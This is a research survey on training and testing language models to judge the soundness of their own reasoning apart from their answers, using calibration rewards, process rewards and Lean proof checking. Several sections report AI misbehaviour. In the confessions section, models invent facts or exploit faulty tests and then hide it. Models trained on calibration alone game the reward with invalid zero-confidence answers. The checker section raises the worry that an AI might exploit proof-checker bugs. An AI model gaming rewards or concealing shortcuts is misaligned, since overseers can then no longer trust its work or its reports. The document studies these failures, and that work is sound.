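1. Collect the model's solutions to problems on which it sometimes reaches right answers by flawed reasoning. Have people label the answer and the reasoning separately, after deciding whether missing steps and harmless slips count as flaws.
2. Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and how likely its reasoning is to start from true premises and make only valid inferences. Put the questions in separate sessions, so that neither number can influence the other.
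3. Score c against the answer labels and v against the reasoning labels, using the Brier score and AUROC.
4. Among the right answers, measure how well v separates sound solutions from flawed ones, and do the same with c.

The last step matters most, because a model that restated c when asked for v could still do well on the third step. Even among right answers, c may be somewhat lower for flawed solutions, since a model that is less confident in its reasoning should be less confident in its answer. So among right answers, v has to separate flawed solutions from sound ones better than c does, not just better than chance.

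The number of flawed solutions with right answers limits the precision of this comparison. With a true AUROC of 0.70 and 500 sound solutions, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04 for 60 flawed solutions and 0.09 for 10. With only 10, an AUROC of 0.70 would be hard to distinguish from one of 0.55.

The equation linking the two probabilities allows a further check. For a deductive problem, c can't be lower than v, and the two numbers imply a chance success rate of

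g = (c − v)/(1 − v)

Reports of c = 0.9 and v = 0.8 together imply that flawed reasoning would reach the right answer half the time. That rate is reasonable for a yes-or-no question but not for an AIME problem, where it would suggest that the model produced the two numbers without accounting for how they relate.

The researcher could also tell the model that its answer is right and ask for v again. In this example, v should rise from 0.8 to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If v instead rises to nearly 1, the model is treating a right answer as proof of good reasoning.

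None of the studies discussed here runs the whole test:

| Study | Confidence in the answer | Confidence in the reasoning | Separate labels | Results for right answers with bad support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mei and colleagues | Yes | For each step, in one prompt | No | No |
| Ishii and colleagues | Yes | For each fact, but not for inferences | Yes | Yes |
| Mavi and colleagues | No, one score for the whole response | For each step | Yes | Yes, but without false alarms |

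Some work from earlier sections covers other parts of this question. Ought's tutorial queries a model about both the steps and the answer, but only for one problem about cookies. Sun and colleagues' graders marked only the reasoning in a thousand flawed solutions with right answers. The graders had not written the solutions themselves, and they gave no separate confidence in the answers.

Ishii and colleagues come closest, and their result is encouraging for factual questions. Extending it to mathematics would mean asking about inferences as well as facts. ProcessBench already has the necessary labels, including those for 521 solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, so researchers could ask models how confident they are in the reasoning and in the conclusion of each without new annotation. That would test how models judge other models' work, but testing whether a model can judge its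 own would still require people to read and label what it writes.

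## Can training teach a model to judge its reasoning separately?

A model could learn to reason better without learning to tell when its reasoning is bad. Early research on training aimed to improve the reasoning itself. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school problems and compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps. People then looked for major mistakes in each version's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

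The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one:

| Training | Solution chosen by | Flawed reasoning among right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Rewards for right answers | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitating people's solutions | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
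| Imitating people's solutions, then rewards for right answers | ORM | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Imitating people's solutions, then rewards for right steps | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise that the flaw rate was 12.4% with training on answers alone and 3.8% with training on steps. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Counting only flaws that both raters saw lowers the rates to 2.1% and 0.5%, while counting flaws that either rater saw raises them to 22.8% and 7.1%.

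Rewarding correct final answers did not visibly harm a model that had first imitated people's solutions. Imitation alone was not enough, since 11.4% of the correct answers chosen by majority vote still had flawed reasoning. The outcome reward model (ORM) reduced this to 4.4%, although it was trained only on final answers. Its scores agreed better with people's labels for individual steps than with the answer labels it was trained on.

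Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. In grade-school arithmetic, wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer, so answer labels can stand in for reasoning labels. They would be a much worse substitute on the olympiad problems where more than half of a small model's right answers had flawed reasoning.

### Training a model to state its confidence

None of those models reported how far to trust its own work. Rewarding only right answers gives a model no reason to do so, because a lucky guess earns as much as a certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer, and add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

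reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 1, its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If it states 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way and the average is 0.45. Stating 0.7 does best, at 0.49. In general, if p is the chance that the answer is right, the average penalty is

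p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A model rewarded only for calibration has no incentive to answer correctly, because it can avoid any penalty by giving a clearly wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, accuracy fell to zero. They also tried a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, in a guessing game with five options. The model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, though the same penalty did not cause this on factual questions.

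RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The model's expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. In mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.67 instead of 0.47.

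#### Why this teaches c and not v

According to the proof, the best q is c, the chance that the answer is right. A model that strikes out the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer (y = 1), so training pushes its confidence towards 1. If it states 0.2 because the method is invalid, its penalty is 0.64. Training therefore rewards doubt about the reasoning only when that doubt helps predict whether the answer is right.

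The HotpotQA prompt asks the model to write an analysis of where its thinking could be wrong, including ambiguous steps, before it gives a confidence score. But the calibration reward depends only on the score and the answer. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues used a simpler prompt because the longer one brought no further benefit. They found that the analyses stayed generic and often ignored the specific steps of the solution.

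To get better analyses, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 that went through each solution step by step. After RLCR training, this version had an AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics, up from 0.67. Looking at the steps evidently helped the model estimate c. The researchers had no labels for the reasoning, so their results don't show whether it also helped the model recognise flawed reasoning behind right answers.

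Most of the improvement doesn't come from the written analysis. When the HotpotQA model was told to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.37.

#### Two numbers about the answer

CALIBER, by Finlay and colleagues, trains a model's confidence before and after reasoning on different targets. If six of a model's eight attempts at a problem are correct, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 0.75 in all eight. The target for its confidence after reasoning is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the other two.

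On mathematics problems, the second number from a 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used only one number. Swapping the two targets made little difference to this model in mathematics, but it raised a 30-billion-parameter model's error from 0.022 to 0.087 and worsened both models' calibration on three other sets of questions.

Training ties the change between the two numbers to whether the answer is right, so the change doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. On questions outside mathematics, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 percentage points on average when its answer was right and fell by about 4 when it was wrong. But suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts, and in one of them it gets the right answer by an invalid method, such as striking out digits. The targets are 0.5 before the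 reasoning and 1 after it, so training rewards the model for becoming more confident after a bad argument.

CALIBER is still useful evidence about v, because it shows that one model can learn to state two probabilities with different meanings if each has its own target. The method would need little change to make the soundness of the reasoning one of those targets, if labels for soundness were available.

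#### Confidence partway through a solution

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* comes closer to the steps. Its method, RLCM, cuts a solution off at several points and makes the model answer immediately from each one. The share of right answers is the Monte Carlo label for that point. A small network reads a confidence for each point from the model's activations, and the model earns an extra reward for

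average confidence at points with labels of at least 0.5 − average confidence at the other points

Suppose four points have labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and the network gives them confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The extra reward is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, multiplied by a small weight.

Across five sets of mathematics problems, RLCM had an average calibration error of 0.091, compared with 0.130 after training on answers alone and 0.189 after RLCR. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three. The model's calibration error was 0.101 before any of this training, so much of RLCM's advantage comes from not making calibration worse. The comparison with RLCR also mixes two kinds of confidence, because RLCR uses a confidence number that the model writes.

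The points with high labels, which the paper calls "correct", are only promising. A solution that strikes out the sixes would have high labels at every point, so nothing would be subtracted and the extra reward would equal the average confidence. RLCM would therefore reward high confidence throughout a false positive. *GRPO-VPS* has the same limitation, because it supervises the reasoning using the model's belief in the correct answer at each stage.

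### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Training can directly shape the reasoning only if part of the reward depends on something other than the answer. Wang and colleagues, who made PRIME, multiply that part by the reward for the answer, so a sound derivation with a slip on the last line gets no reward. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds the two parts instead, so any intermediate result that passes its own check is rewarded even if the model never submits a valid final answer.

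#### Marking against a rubric

Mang and colleagues developed a reward for reasoning to get rid of the miracle steps and other flaws they had found behind right answers:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a marking scheme for each problem, worth 10 points. It has to work for any valid method and to demand the justifications that flawed solutions tend to omit, such as checking that x isn't 0 before dividing by it.
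2. Gemini marks a range of solutions using these schemes.
3. A model with 4 billion parameters learns to reproduce Gemini's marks.
4. This marker then scores the solutions of another 4-billion-parameter model during training, and the score is the reward.

On AIME 2024, the model solved 62.6% of problems with a right answer and acceptable reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Across four sets of problems, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to more detailed solutions leaving more room for small mistakes.

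Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the training marks and decided which solutions counted as acceptable in the final test. Training would therefore not penalise a flaw that Gemini always misses, and the final test would not detect it. However, a large bias towards right answers is unlikely, since Gemini rarely accepted a solution that human annotators had rejected. Its instructions may help prevent such a bias by asking it to look for flaws and, if it finds any, to explain why the answer still came out right.

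The small marker is a weaker judge. Mang and colleagues tested it on solutions with right answers. The reasoning was flawed in 98.2% of the solutions it gave a 0, but also in 17.6% of those it gave full marks. A model can therefore get the maximum reward for a flawed solution.

The same figures show that the mark is informative about v. Among those right answers, v is about 0.82 for full marks and about 0.02 for a mark of 0. But this is a separate model's judgement of a solution. Mang and colleagues trained the solver to write better solutions, not to identify which were sound.

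#### Checking steps by rule

Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, avoid using a language model as a judge during training. They chose a medical task with fixed rules, which is to rate the risk that a clinical trial's design has biased its results. To assess how a trial assigned patients to groups, the model answers up to four questions in order:

- Does the report describe how the trial randomised patients?
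- Was the method really random?
- Could anyone have predicted the next assignment?
- Did the groups probably differ at the start?

Each answer comes from a short list, and a published set of rules turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. For example, the risk is high if the method wasn't random. A program rewards the model for each correct question and answer and for the correct final rating.

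On the main test, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rated 87.9% of cases correctly with this reward, compared with 81.5% with a reward for the final rating alone. Its rating followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the best of three much larger models without this training. Pronesti and colleagues don't give that figure for the model rewarded only for final ratings, so we can't tell how much of the consistency came from rewarding the steps. The 87.9% accuracy also doesn't quite fit their other figures. They report that 75.0% of cases were both consistent and correct, so even if the model rated all of the 10.5% inconsistent cases correctly, its accuracy would be only 85.5%.

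The rules are exact, but the answers the program treats as correct came from Llama 3.1 405B. Pronesti and colleagues gave Llama each trial's true rating and asked for steps that would "justify the ground truth value". A high rating can result from a method that wasn't random or from groups that differed at the start, so Llama could give the wrong reason and still reach the right rating. The program would then reward the model for repeating that mistake. Two students checked 20 cases and found 96.7% of the answers correct, which is reassuring, but 20 cases is a small sample when there are thousands of training cases.

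Two other results suggest that the model learned mostly from the reward for the final rating. Without that reward, accuracy was only 40.2%, even though the correct rating follows automatically from correct answers to the questions. When language models judged the steps instead, accuracy was 78.2% or 76.8%, lower than with no reward for steps.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar approach in which a program extracts claims from the model's reasoning and compares them with known facts about the problem. This can catch a false premise or a wrong intermediate result, but it would miss an invalid step to a true claim unless the program also checked how the model reached that claim.

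The judge's training can also introduce the bias towards right answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes RL Tango, a system that trains a solver together with a model that checks its steps, and rewards both according to outcomes. This does little to teach the checker to reject a bad step that leads to a right answer.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

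In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a model to judge its own reasoning in proofs. Proof problems often state the conclusion, as in "prove that", so a solution can't earn credit just for reaching it, and a grader has to look at the argument.

A verifier was first trained on expert grades to score each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The verifier could match an expert's low grade while reporting errors that don't exist, so another model checks whether the reported errors are real. Adding this check raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.

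The model that writes the proofs also has to grade them by the same standard. Shao and colleagues added this because a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go often declared it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The verifier's grade counts for 0.76 of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 0.24. If the model's written criticisms are sound, the rewards are as follows:

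| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore gets more reward for admitting that a proof is flawed than for claiming it is perfect, and still more for fixing the flaw. With many rounds of checking and revision, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs it graded highest also got better grades from the verifier than its proofs did on average. This is evidence of useful self-assessment, though the same verifier had also supplied the training signal.

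Of these methods, this one comes closest to training a model to report v, but the grade isn't a probability. Its accuracy score is 1 minus the distance between the self-grade and the verifier's grade. Suppose the verifier will give a proof 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. A self-grade of 1 scores 0.7 on average, while a self-grade of 0.7 would score only 0.58, if the model could give one. The model therefore scores best by reporting the more likely verdict without its uncertainty. Squaring the distance, as RLCR does, would make 0.7 the best report.

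The method also doesn't show that a model can keep v separate from c, because the conclusion of a proof is usually not in doubt. To find out, someone would have to test the model on problems with numerical answers, where it could check the answer instead of grading the argument.

#### Confessions

A model can be rewarded for grading a proof well, but a model that has cheated may have reason to hide it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a second message after its answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A language model judges how honest this confession is, and that judgement alone determines the confession's reward. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

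OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing facts or exploiting a faulty test. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 44% if the model misbehaved in 10% of cases, but about 9% if it misbehaved in 50%. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, partly because the model often confessed without it.

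Confessions report whether a model followed its instructions, and a flawed derivation may not violate any. A user could change that by telling the model to make only valid inferences, but the model can confess only to problems it has noticed. It might admit to knowingly writing down a remembered answer, but it wouldn't report cancelling digits as an error if it believed the method was valid. A confession also describes what happened without giving a probability.

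Rewarding v separately from the solution is useful because, if a low v reduced the solution's reward, the model would learn to report a high v.

### What a reward for v would need

The simplest reward for v would copy RLCR and change the label. The model would state v as well as c, and receive a second penalty of (v − s)², where s is 1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if it isn't. By the same algebra as before, the model does best on average by reporting the probability that s = 1.

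In practice, the model would learn to report the chance that the judge accepts its reasoning. Gemini accepted about 83% of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' annotators accepted, and 3% of those they rejected. If a solution has a 0.8 chance of being sound by the annotators' standard, the model would learn to report 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.67. A judge biased towards right answers would make the reported v too high instead. If it accepted every sound solution and half of the flawed ones with right answers, the model would report 0.7 for a right answer with a true v of 0.4.

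The choice of training problems also matters. Suppose 2% of a model's solutions are false positives, and in the rest the reasoning and answer are either both right or both wrong. If the model knew exactly which answers were right, repeating c as v would add an average loss of only 0.02 per solution, which training might never correct. On problems where 40% of solutions were false positives, the added loss would average 0.4.

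Another option is to apply the second penalty only to right answers. Whether an answer is right would then give no information about s, so the model would no longer benefit from repeating c. But it would learn a slightly different number, the chance that its reasoning is sound if its answer is right. For a deductive problem, this is v/c, so a reader would have to multiply it by c to get v. For example, if a model reported 0.75 for this number and 0.8 for c, v would be 0.6.

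## What changes when a computer can check every step?

Most of the judges used to train models to reason better were other language models, which sometimes accept bad reasoning. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can judge the reasoning instead. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every inference follows by fixed rules. Lean is the most popular such system among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

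Here is Mr Ponens's argument about the Spurs in Lean:

```
theorem spurs (P W : Prop) (rule : P → W) (game : P) : W := rule game
```

P stands for "the Spurs play the Pistons" and W for "the Spurs win". The brackets list what the proof may assume: `rule`, a proof that P implies W, and `game`, a proof of P. The W before `:=` is the conclusion, and the proof, `rule game`, applies `rule` to `game`. Lean checks that `rule` turns any proof of P into a proof of W and that `game` is a proof of P, so it accepts the result as a proof of W.

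Suppose someone assumes that the Spurs won and tries to prove that they played the Pistons by applying `rule` to a proof of W. Lean rejects this because `rule` works only on proofs of P.

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 would also fail in Lean, because someone would first have to prove that (10a + b)/(10b + c) equals a/c for all digits, and 16/65 is a counterexample. Lean would still accept a proof of 16/64 = 1/4 by ordinary arithmetic. If a model strikes out the sixes in its written explanation and attaches that arithmetic proof, Lean's approval applies only to the proof, and the explanation still deserves a v near 0.

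### The doubts that remain

Even experts can be unsure of their own long arguments. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users in 2021 to check a complicated new proof. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

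A checker almost removes this kind of doubt, however long the proof is. Suppose a proof has 17 million lines, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that a human reader would miss. The chance that the proof has no such errors is about one in 24 million. With a checker, the risk no longer builds up line by line, because the same small program checks every line.

The remaining risk is that the checker itself is faulty. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked to. Users can guard against bugs by running several independently written checkers on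 the same proof. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory.

A proof can also pass the check illegitimately by relying on an added axiom, such as one that asserts the theorem. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones.

A computer check doesn't guarantee that the formal theorem is the one its author had in mind. If the two match with probability 0.95, and the checker's approval is correct with probability 0.9999, then c for the intended theorem is at least about 0.95, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the theorem was translated correctly.

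### Proving the wrong statement

Xena gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is false. Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove this statement.

Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd. But in Lean, 3x² + x + 5 also has a coefficient of 0 for x³ and every higher power, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. The project has fixed 291 unfaithful statements. Nearly half misrepresented the original, for example by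 leaving out a condition, and about a third came from overlooking how Lean defines something.

The original problem can also be misstated. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion thread for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement. It did contain an unintended extra condition, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The bigger flaw was in Erdős's original version. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Aristotle's reasoning was sound and its conclusion true, but it had solved an easier problem than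 the intended one.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main result. Xena reports this for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume it did.

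No proof checker can confirm that a formal statement matches an English one, so people and language models have to judge this. Models can approve far too many translations. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an automated judge approved 97.5% of one system's translations of competition problems, while people approved 62.7%.

A successful proof is some evidence that the theorem was stated correctly, because many mistakes in the statement would make it false and therefore impossible to prove. Xena applies this to the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that the company Axiom proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author doesn't know of anyone who has checked them carefully. The strongest evidence by far that the definitions are right is that the proof worked. But a successful proof would not reveal a mistake like the one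 about odd coefficients, which makes a theorem easier to prove.

An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that were unfaithful to the intended problem. Seven had minor changes that left them at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could give a system credit for proving less than intended.

### The Riemann hypothesis before and after its proof

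Mathematicians can also be confident of a conjecture before anyone has proved it. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, have real part ½. Most number theorists came to believe this, although some, including J. E. Littlewood, doubted it.

Number theorists had several kinds of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found them all on the critical line, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). Mathematicians had also proved that infinitely many zeros lie there, and had proved a similar hypothesis for related functions over finite fields. But none of this ruled out an exception further along. Number theorists had good reason to be careful about patterns in calculations, because a standard estimate of the number of primes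 below a given number is too high in every case anyone has calculated, yet Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first number for which it is too low probably has more than 300 digits.

A mathematician who opened a new claimed proof in 2025 could therefore reasonably have had a high c and a very low v. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that such proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Yet every failed proof of the hypothesis had a true conclusion, so the chance success rate, g, was 1, and the truth of the conclusion was no evidence for the argument.

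On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had discovered with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in it, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
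2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The statement was unusually trustworthy because it was already part of Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It is also short. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part ½, except the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It excludes the number 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean has to assign it a value.

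Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to accept it, and con-leche took just over three. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof, but he published the files so that others could repeat the checks. Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves.

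The proof raised v from almost nothing to nearly 1, while c was already high and had little room to rise. But it hasn't yet given mathematicians an argument they can follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Other Lean proofs can build on the formal proof's results immediately, but people have to work out its ideas before they can use them elsewhere.

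### Research proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematical proofs are still written for people, and experts have to read them to find the errors. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted while others tried the problems with AI. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that people had a week to try the problems, there were no fixed rules, and the organisers didn't grade the results.

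*RMA* (2026) presents a system for research mathematics. Experts judged solutions without knowing which system had written them, and a solution counted as correct or incorrect only if all the experts assigned to it agreed. Otherwise it counted as inconclusive. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had released no solution to four of the ten problems, and *RMA* counted these as failures when comparing how many problems each system solved. But a reader is better off with no proof than with a wrong one that takes days to check, and a system that withholds its weak proofs is in effect reporting a low v for them.

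The organisers graded the second batch, in which four systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, tried ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that for seven of the problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, though not necessarily the same system each time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) examined 16 of the proofs, leaving out those from an especially error-prone system and those on which the referees disagreed. Only three were correct, and the referees had found 24 errors in the other 13.

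In the third batch, released in October 2026, a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer scored zero. This rewards a system for knowing when its reasoning is bad. If a correct proof earned 1 point and a wrong one lost w, a system should submit a proof only when

v > w/(1 + w)

The threshold is 0.5 if w is 1, and 0.75 if w is 3.

### Single steps and whole arguments

Formal checking might be more practical if models could translate and prove one step at a time. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests the proving part, using textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis divided into 26,116 gaps. Each gap has a goal and the facts available at that point, including the results of earlier steps. The model has to write a Lean proof of the goal from those facts.

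They compared eight models on 280 gaps from different exercises, and on the 280 complete exercises. The models had eight attempts at each, with at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Single gaps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
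| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, tied on single gaps, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 60 whole exercises and Claude Opus 4.8 only 39. Goedel-Prover, a small model specialised in Lean, proved far fewer gaps than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but more whole exercises.

Some drop in the success rate is inevitable on whole exercises, because a proof fails if any step fails. An exercise has 8.66 gaps on average, and a model that closed each with an independent probability of 0.879 would close all of them about 33% of the time. Both leading models did worse than that on whole exercises, where they also had to find the intermediate steps and fit the proof into the same number of tokens. With a far larger token budget, models can assemble enormous proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Still, a high success rate on separate steps is not enough to establish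 a whole argument.

A failed attempt at a formal proof is also weak evidence against the original reasoning. Xie, Hui and colleagues cite another benchmark on which several models wrote many proofs in ordinary language that judges considered fully correct, but the models almost never proved the same theorems in Lean. So v should rise to nearly 1 if Lean accepts a faithful translation of an argument, but fall only slightly if the model can't produce a proof that Lean accepts, because the model may just be bad at Lean.

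Formal checking could also supply some of the labels needed to train a model to report v. Xie, Hui and colleagues describe FoVer, a method that uses formal tools to label errors in individual steps. Unlike Monte Carlo labels, FoVer's labels don't depend on whether the solution later reaches the right answer.

### Where there is no checker

Software is the main field outside mathematics where formal proofs are practical, because a program's behaviour can be described exactly. There too, a proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers had to revise the formal specification extensively until it matched what they intended.

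Most other reasoning depends on premises that no program can derive from axioms. In the medical task from the previous section, fixed rules turn answers about a clinical trial into a rating of its risk of bias. A checker could confirm that the rating follows from the answers, but someone still has to read the trial report and decide whether the researchers assigned patients at random. A diagnosis is harder to check, because even accurate premises about a patient's symptoms usually make it only probable. Lean could check a doctor's calculation of that probability, but not whether the figures used were right for this patient.
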